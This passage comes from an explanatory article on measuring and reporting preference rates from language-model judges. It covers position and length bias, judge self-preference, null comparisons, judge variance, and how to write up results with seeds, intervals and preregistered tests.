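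$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac12$$

whatever the value of $q$. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same result on average and needs half as many verdicts. If a team does judge both orders, the two verdicts on a pair still count as one observation.

Averaging both orders restores the 50% chance level but doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when researchers swapped the order. With both orders averaged, that judge would give almost every model a rate near 50%, regardless of quality. In a milder hypothetical case, a judge automatically picks the first answer in half of all comparisons and prefers the tested model in 60% of the rest. The tested model wins 80% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which is 5 points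 above chance instead of the 10 it would be without the position bias.

Repeating the judging in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, found that repeated runs in the same order agreed on 83–87% of verdicts, but win rates shifted dramatically when the order of the videos changed.

### Length-controlled win rates

Swapping the order of two answers can't remove a preference for the longer one, because their lengths stay the same. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. The paper calls this a mild preference, and some of it may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more useful information. But if a tested model always wrote longer answers than an equally good baseline, a preference of that size would be enough to produce a significant difference from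 50% in a large experiment.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a widely used correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = a + b\,d_j + c_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the tested model wins on prompt $j$, and $d_j$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. The coefficient $b$ measures the effect of length, $c_j$ measures how much the prompt favours the tested model, and $a$ is the model's remaining advantage. The program sets every $d_j$ to zero, predicts the win probabilities again and averages them. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

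For example, suppose a model's answers are typically 120 words longer, with $a = 0.04$, $b = 0.002$ per word and $c_j = 0$. The model wins 57% of comparisons at its usual length but would win 51% at equal length, so most of its lead comes from length. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

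The regression needs answers of varied lengths. If every answer in the example were exactly 120 words longer, the values $a = 0.28$ and $b = 0$ would fit just as well, and the length-controlled rate would be 57% instead of 51%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when the lengths vary too little. The regression can also overcorrect. If training taught a model to include a necessary warning, the regression may attribute the warning's benefit to the extra words.

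The prompt can also specify the answer's length. On public benchmarks, Anand found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between an answer's length and its score. On a set of prompts with explicit format and length limits, the correlation was −0.004. These results are for absolute scores, where a judge rates one answer at a time.

### The judge's own style

A judge may also favour its own answers or ones that resemble them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models answered medical questions and ranked each other's answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The result depends on whether answers are ranked or scored. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

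Familiarity may be part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which includes their own. A judge may also be bad at difficult questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, subtracts how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

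The names in a prompt could also matter. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its matches when told that it was ChatGPT, 53% when given no identity, and 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. The study mainly tested word associations, so it doesn't show how much identity affects verdicts on answers, but it is a good reason to leave model names out of a judging prompt.

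*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which uses GPT-5.1 to write and judge answers, argues that self-preference favours neither side because the same model wrote both answers. This argument is weaker for an aligned model, even when it is compared with its own version before alignment. If the preference data came from the judge or a related model, training may have moved the tested model towards the judge's style. In that case, a judge from an unrelated model family is a useful check.

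### Comparing the baseline with itself

A null comparison measures the chance level directly. The team generates a second set of answers from the baseline, treats them as the tested model's answers and sends them through the same evaluation. Since both sets come from the same model, any long-run rate other than 50% must be caused by the evaluation. With the invented judge and a fixed order, the null comparison would give about 55%.

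The team should account for the uncertainty in this estimate. If three null comparisons give 54%, 55% and 56%, Welch's test between these rates and the main example's 54%, 57% and 60% gives a $t$ of 1.10 and a one-tailed p-value of about 0.19.

Null comparisons can also show whether the test works. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) split language models' survey answers about the same product, sneakers, into two groups. For two Mistral models, a sign test at the 5% level found a difference in 18–29% of samples in the smaller designs and 54–68% in the larger ones. A permutation test found a difference in 1–8% of samples.

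*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a null test in which Kaplan compared two samples of answers to questions about self-interest for each of 40 model versions. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 points between the samples, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone. A classifier labelled each answer separately, so the test checks a difference between two absolute rates rather than a pairwise preference.

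A retrained copy of the baseline also reflects variation from training. One copy isn't enough, because the retrained baselines in the earlier invented example had preference rates from 46% to 54% against the original.

Null comparisons can't detect a bias towards length or style, because both sets of answers have about the same length and style. To test for a length bias, a team could pad the baseline's answers without adding information and compare the padded answers with the originals.

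### Judge offsets in absolute scores

Some judges are more generous than others. If a judge adds $\gamma$ points to every score, it changes each model's absolute score but not the difference between two models:

$$(\mu_A + \gamma) - (\mu_B + \gamma) = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

Results about generous and strict judges therefore can't be applied directly to preference rates.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer and judge two sets of conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, each model answered every question ten times, and all five judges scored each answer from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one randomly chosen judge, differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score. The share is high because averaging over 80 questions divides the variance from questions by 80 but leaves the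 variance from the choice of judge unchanged. For Qwen, the contributions are 0.019 from questions and 0.947 from the judge. Differences between judges also dominated on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations.

These are absolute scores. Subtracting the published averages for pairs of models shows how much of the judges' disagreement cancels on MT-Bench:

| Difference in average score | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
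|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini minus GPT | 0.11 | 0.17 | −0.47 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gemini minus Qwen | 0.00 | 0.59 | 2.11 | 2.72 | 2.69 |

The judges' scores for Gemini range from 8.02 to 9.88, but four of the five judges put Gemini ahead of GPT by almost the same amount. The fifth, GPT, puts itself ahead. Qwen rates itself level with Gemini, while three other judges put Qwen more than two points behind. Comparing scores from the same judge cancels out how high or low that judge scores in general, but not its preference for a particular model.

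*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes a similar point about confidence intervals. A typical interval reflects only the sample of questions, so it keeps shrinking as questions are added, even if another judge or another wording of the judging prompt would give a different result. Messing had three judges rate 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, disagreements over particular answers for 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording for 12.4%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

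In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. This gap applies to claims about absolute ratings that are meant to hold for other judges and prompts. His analysis leaves out a judge's tendency to favour a particular model, which matters most in a comparison.

Messing also studied 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, using three judges and five prompts. In a simulation based on 1–5 ratings, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. It contained that average more often with 100 matches because the interval was wider. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with human votes by 5.5 points for ratings but only 1.3 points when judges chose directly between two answers. Direct choices seem to depend less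 on the judge and prompt.

### Judge variance in pairwise choices

Anand tested both kinds of judging. The main experiment used 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each), nine judges and a 0–5 scale. He measured reliability, the share of variance in the results that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{SJ}^2}$$

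where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{SJ}^2$ is the variance from judges favouring particular systems. For absolute scores on MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones. For pairwise choices in both orders, it was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.

Anand concludes that one judge is enough for pairwise choices. That is true for ranking systems as different as his, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but not for detecting small differences. His estimate of $\sigma_{SJ}^2$ is 0.0011, so a judge typically raises or lowers a particular system's win rate by 3.3 points. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems' win rates is

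$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} = 0.092$$

or 9.2 points. The corresponding figure for 500 questions is 10.1 points. Anand attributes the difficulty of detecting small gains to having only a few hundred questions, but by his own formula most of it comes from using one judge. A second judge lowers the figure for 500 questions to 7.5 points. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% of the gains were below the limit for one judge. These estimates are rough because they come from four judges and 11 systems.

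The calculation is for comparing two systems' win rates against the same baseline, not for comparing one rate with 50%. Suppose a judge likes the baseline's style, and this lowers every system's win rate by 4 points. The difference between two systems stays the same, but each rate is 4 points too low when compared with 50%. A test against 50% therefore has to account for the judge's bias for or against the baseline.

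### Several judges and human checks

Using several judges averages out the preferences on which they differ. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to answers in rotation, which requires no more judgments than using one judge throughout. With five judgments per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. But this test used the panel's average as the standard, so a bias shared by all five judges would remain.

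Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, took several of these precautions. They judged answers in both orders, split ties equally and used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The trained model's preference rates against its starting model were 65.9% and 63.8% on one dataset, and 62.3% and 62.2% on the other, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used. However, both judges come from OpenAI and may share a bias toward the same length or style. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), one of four judges had no length bias while the other three did, so a more varied panel can reveal a bias that wouldn't show up by comparing similar judges.

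Human verdicts on part of the data provide another check, but the overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the judge and the humans agree on 70 of 100 comparisons. If the judge favours the tested model in 15 of the other 30 and the baseline in 15, its preference rate matches the humans'. If it favours the tested model in 20 and the baseline in 10, its rate is 10 points too high, although agreement is still 70%. Teams should report how often the judge favoured each model when it disagreed with the humans.

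Detecting a small bias this way takes many human verdicts. With 30% disagreement, a check of 200 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points on the judge's bias, so it could easily miss the invented judge's 5-point bias. People can also prefer longer answers, and they can be less consistent than language models. In a study of summaries, Anand found that disagreement about particular systems, relative to the real differences between them, was 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The judges in that study gave absolute scores, and these ratios measure consistency, not accuracy.

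## How to write up the result

If a team reports the invented example as "57 ± 3, significant", a reader can't tell what the team repeated, what the 3 measures or which test the team ran. Even if the 3 is an SD, the two-tailed p-value depends on the number of runs, and is 0.056 with three runs but 0.006 with five.

A full version describes the same three runs like this (the details about the judge are also invented):

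> We trained the model three times from the same checkpoint on the same data, changing only the seed (1, 2 and 3). Each trained model answered the same 200 prompts once. Judge X (version of 1 May 2026) compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline checkpoint. We gave it the two answers in random order, without model names. None of the 600 comparisons was a tie; we had planned to count ties as half a win. The preference rates were 54%, 57% and 60% (108, 114 and 120 wins), with a mean of 57% and a sample SD of 3 points. The 95% t-interval for the mean is 49.5% to 64.5%. A two-tailed one-sample t-test against 50%, which we chose before training, gives t = 4.04 with 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.056. These were the only training runs we started. We did not show, at the 5% level, that the training method beats this baseline on these prompts.

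A team that had chosen a one-tailed test before training would instead report p = 0.028 and a lower limit of 51.9%, and explain why it was not interested in detecting a decline.

### What a reader can check

A reader who has the three rates can recalculate the mean, the SD and $t$, and see whether one run differs from the others. Rates of 55%, 55.5% and 60.5% would also appear as "57 ± 3", even though most of the spread comes from the last run.

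Readers can use the number of prompts to check the reported rates for mistakes. With 200 prompts and no ties, every run-level rate must be a multiple of half a percentage point, so a rate of 56.8% would mean that some verdicts are missing or that someone mistyped a number. If ties count as half a win, the rates can be multiples of a quarter of a percentage point.

Readers can work out from the description of the runs which claim the test can support. Here the seed changed but the baseline and the prompts didn't, so the result applies to the training method compared with one checkpoint on these 200 prompts. Giving the judge's version lets another team repeat the judging, and the random order rules out the simplest reason the chance level might not be 50%. The statement that the team left out no runs is harder to verify, but making it falsely would be more serious than failing to mention omitted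 runs.

Even the full version doesn't let a reader calculate how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. To make that possible, the team has to publish a table with one row per comparison (only 600 rows in the invented example), listing the prompt, the training seed, the order of the answers and the verdict.

### Wording for one, three and ten runs

A team that can afford only one training run should write about the checkpoint and not about the method. If it had trained only the second invented model, it could write:

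> We trained one model. It won 114 of 200 comparisons with the baseline, a preference rate of 57% (95% Wilson interval 50.1% to 63.7%). This result applies to this checkpoint on prompts of this kind. It does not show how another model trained the same way would perform.

The abstract should then also say "our model" instead of "our method". The Wilson interval just excludes 50%, but the exact binomial test gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.056, so before judging starts, the team must decide which of the two it will use.

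With three runs, the full version above is suitable. The team can add a separate claim about the models it actually trained:

> Averaged over these three models, the preference rate on prompts of this kind is 57% (95% interval 51.6% to 62.4%, from the variation between prompts).

The team shouldn't present this interval as the uncertainty of the training method.

With ten runs and a retrained baseline, the team can compare two training methods. These rates are also invented:

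> We trained ten models with the new method and ten with the baseline method, using seeds 1 to 10 for each. The judge compared the two models with the same seed on the same 200 prompts. The preference rates were 55%, 51%, 58%, 60%, 49%, 54%, 57%, 52%, 59% and 55% (mean 55%, SD 3.6 points, 95% t-interval 52.4% to 57.6%). A two-tailed one-sample t-test against 50% gives t = 4.40 with 9 degrees of freedom and p = 0.0017. On these prompts, the judge prefers answers from models trained with the new method.

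The observed lead is smaller than in the three-run example, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Someone who trains one new pair of models can expect a preference rate between about 46% and 64%, so the new method could still lose.

The claim also applies only to the 200 prompts tested. If the prompt variance were 1,050, as in the earlier invented design table, the standard error for new prompts would be 2.56 points instead of 1.14, and the p-value would rise to about 0.05. A team that can train 20 models should therefore use more than 200 prompts.

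### Results below 50% and inconclusive results

A result below 50% needs the same details as a result above it. For the earlier invented runs with rates of 38%, 40% and 42%, the team could write:

> The judge preferred the baseline in all three runs. The mean preference rate was 40% (SD 2 points, 95% t-interval 35.0% to 45.0%). A two-tailed t-test against 50% gives t = −8.66 with 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.013. On these prompts, training made the judge less likely to prefer the model's answers.

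"The method did not improve the preference rate" would be true but would hide the decline.

For an inconclusive result, the interval shows what the experiment leaves open. In the main invented example, the team could write:

> The mean preference rate was 57%, but the 95% interval (49.5% to 64.5%) includes 50%. Three runs are too few to tell whether the method makes no difference or improves the rate by as much as 14 points.

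The team shouldn't write that the two models "perform equally well", because it hasn't tested for equivalence. It also shouldn't call the result "marginally significant", because that would present a missed threshold as a weaker kind of success.

### Fixing the seeds and the decision rule beforehand

The full version describes some decisions that the team made before training. Readers can verify them only if the team recorded its plan publicly. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, shows how to do this for a benchmark of AI models that play a new strategy game. He wrote down his questions and the answers he expected before running the games that would settle them. He used game seeds 1 to 1,000 for development and kept seeds 100,001 to 100,100 for the test. Every pair of players met twice on each test seed that he used, once from each side of the board.

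Under the decision rule, one player counted as better than another only if its 95% Wilson interval lay entirely above the other's. Otherwise the two were "not distinguishable". Without draws, this is the same as requiring the winner's interval to lie above 50%, so a team could apply the rule unchanged to a preference rate.

One result shows why the rule has to come first. A model called Nimble won 32 of 50 games against a simple search program, with no draws. Its interval runs from 50.1% to 75.9%, so under Lucca's rule it is better. An exact two-tailed binomial test on the same 50 games gives a p-value of 0.065. Someone who chose between these methods after the games could report either conclusion. (Both methods also treat the games as independent, although they came from only 25 seeds.)

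Lucca predicted that small language models restricted to legal moves would beat a player that moves at random. The Llama model won 10% of its games against the random player and lost 74%, and he reports the prediction as refuted. He also changed the plan several times, and recorded each change before playing the games it affected. For example, he cut one set of games from 25 seeds to six and later extended some of its pairings back to 25. If he had already seen the results from the first six seeds, they could have influenced which pairings he extended, but readers at least know that he made the choice.

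The seeds in this benchmark generate game maps, and all the models were already trained. For a claim about a training method, the plan should list the training seeds as well as the prompts, the judge's version, how ties are handled, the statistical test and whether it is one- or two-tailed, and the acceptable reasons for leaving out a run.

### Producing the statement with software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library, released in July 2026, that turns a table of individual scores into a one-line result. The table needs columns for item, model and score. The result gives the difference between two models, a 95% interval, the test name, the p-value and the number of items. In the example for the library's main function, the difference is 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.3, a p-value of 0.025 and 1,319 items.

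A team could use the library for preference verdicts by scoring the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0. For the second invented run, the library would report a difference of 14 points (57% minus 43%), which the team would halve and add to 50 to get the preference rate. The library's paired permutation test would give a p-value of about 0.056, as the binomial test does.

The table can also have a column for repeated answers to the same item. If a team enters its training seeds there, the library's clustered interval resamples whole prompts but keeps the same three models. The output would list 200 items, which readers could mistake for the number of independent observations in a test of the training method. The team itself has to run a separate t-test on the run-level rates and add the details about seeds, judge and answer order.

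Chandrahas also used the library to examine a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. He compared all 36 pairs and applied Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each had a corrected p-value of 0.065. All three p-values would be below 0.05 without the correction, so readers need to know how many comparisons a team made. The other five gaps each had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 1/10,000. Because 1/10,000 is apparently the lowest uncorrected p-value the simulation could produce, a team should report 0.0036 as an upper limit and state the number of reshuffles.

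### What current guidance requires

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. In 2021, its only question about statistics was whether authors had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times" (Recht, 2025, *standard error of what now*). In 2023, NeurIPS widened the question to include other information about statistical significance. Recht thinks the original question was reasonable, since some methods give stable results and others vary wildly, but he criticises the later additions as "statistics creep".

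The original checklist question is too broad for a preference rate, since someone who reports only "57 ± 3, significant" could answer yes. Authors can also answer no. The 2021 NeurIPS guidelines accepted the amount of computation required as a reason for leaving out error bars. The checklist is still compulsory, but NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in this year's handbook that answering no to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

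McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is more specific. It lists the exact number of training and evaluation runs, a clear definition of the statistics, and a mean with a measure of variation. An author who follows it would have to report a false number to present three rounds of judging as three training runs.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes further recommendations, such as qualifying claims and considering publishing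 results for individual items as well as averages.

The Princeton researchers also list two sources of random variation that the draft covers, the choice of test items and the randomness in a model's answers. Neither includes variation between training runs, so a team could account for both and still leave out the uncertainty that matters most for a claim about a training method. The researchers want repeated runs, meaning repeated attempts by a finished model, to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task themselves. They warn against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance.

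NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version of its January draft. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the draft. *Best Practice* builds on the draft to guide outside evaluators, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Two of its recommendations apply to preference rates. It recommends using the same grader for every model and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), another draft, released on November 24, concerns a different kind of evaluation.

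There are few figures on how often language-model papers report runs, error bars or tests. Chandrahas cites Dror and colleagues, who in 2018 surveyed papers from the journal TACL and from ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and found that authors routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. He also cites Card and colleagues, who found in 2020 that many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed. Both studies predate the common use of language models as judges, so they may not describe current papers on preference rates.
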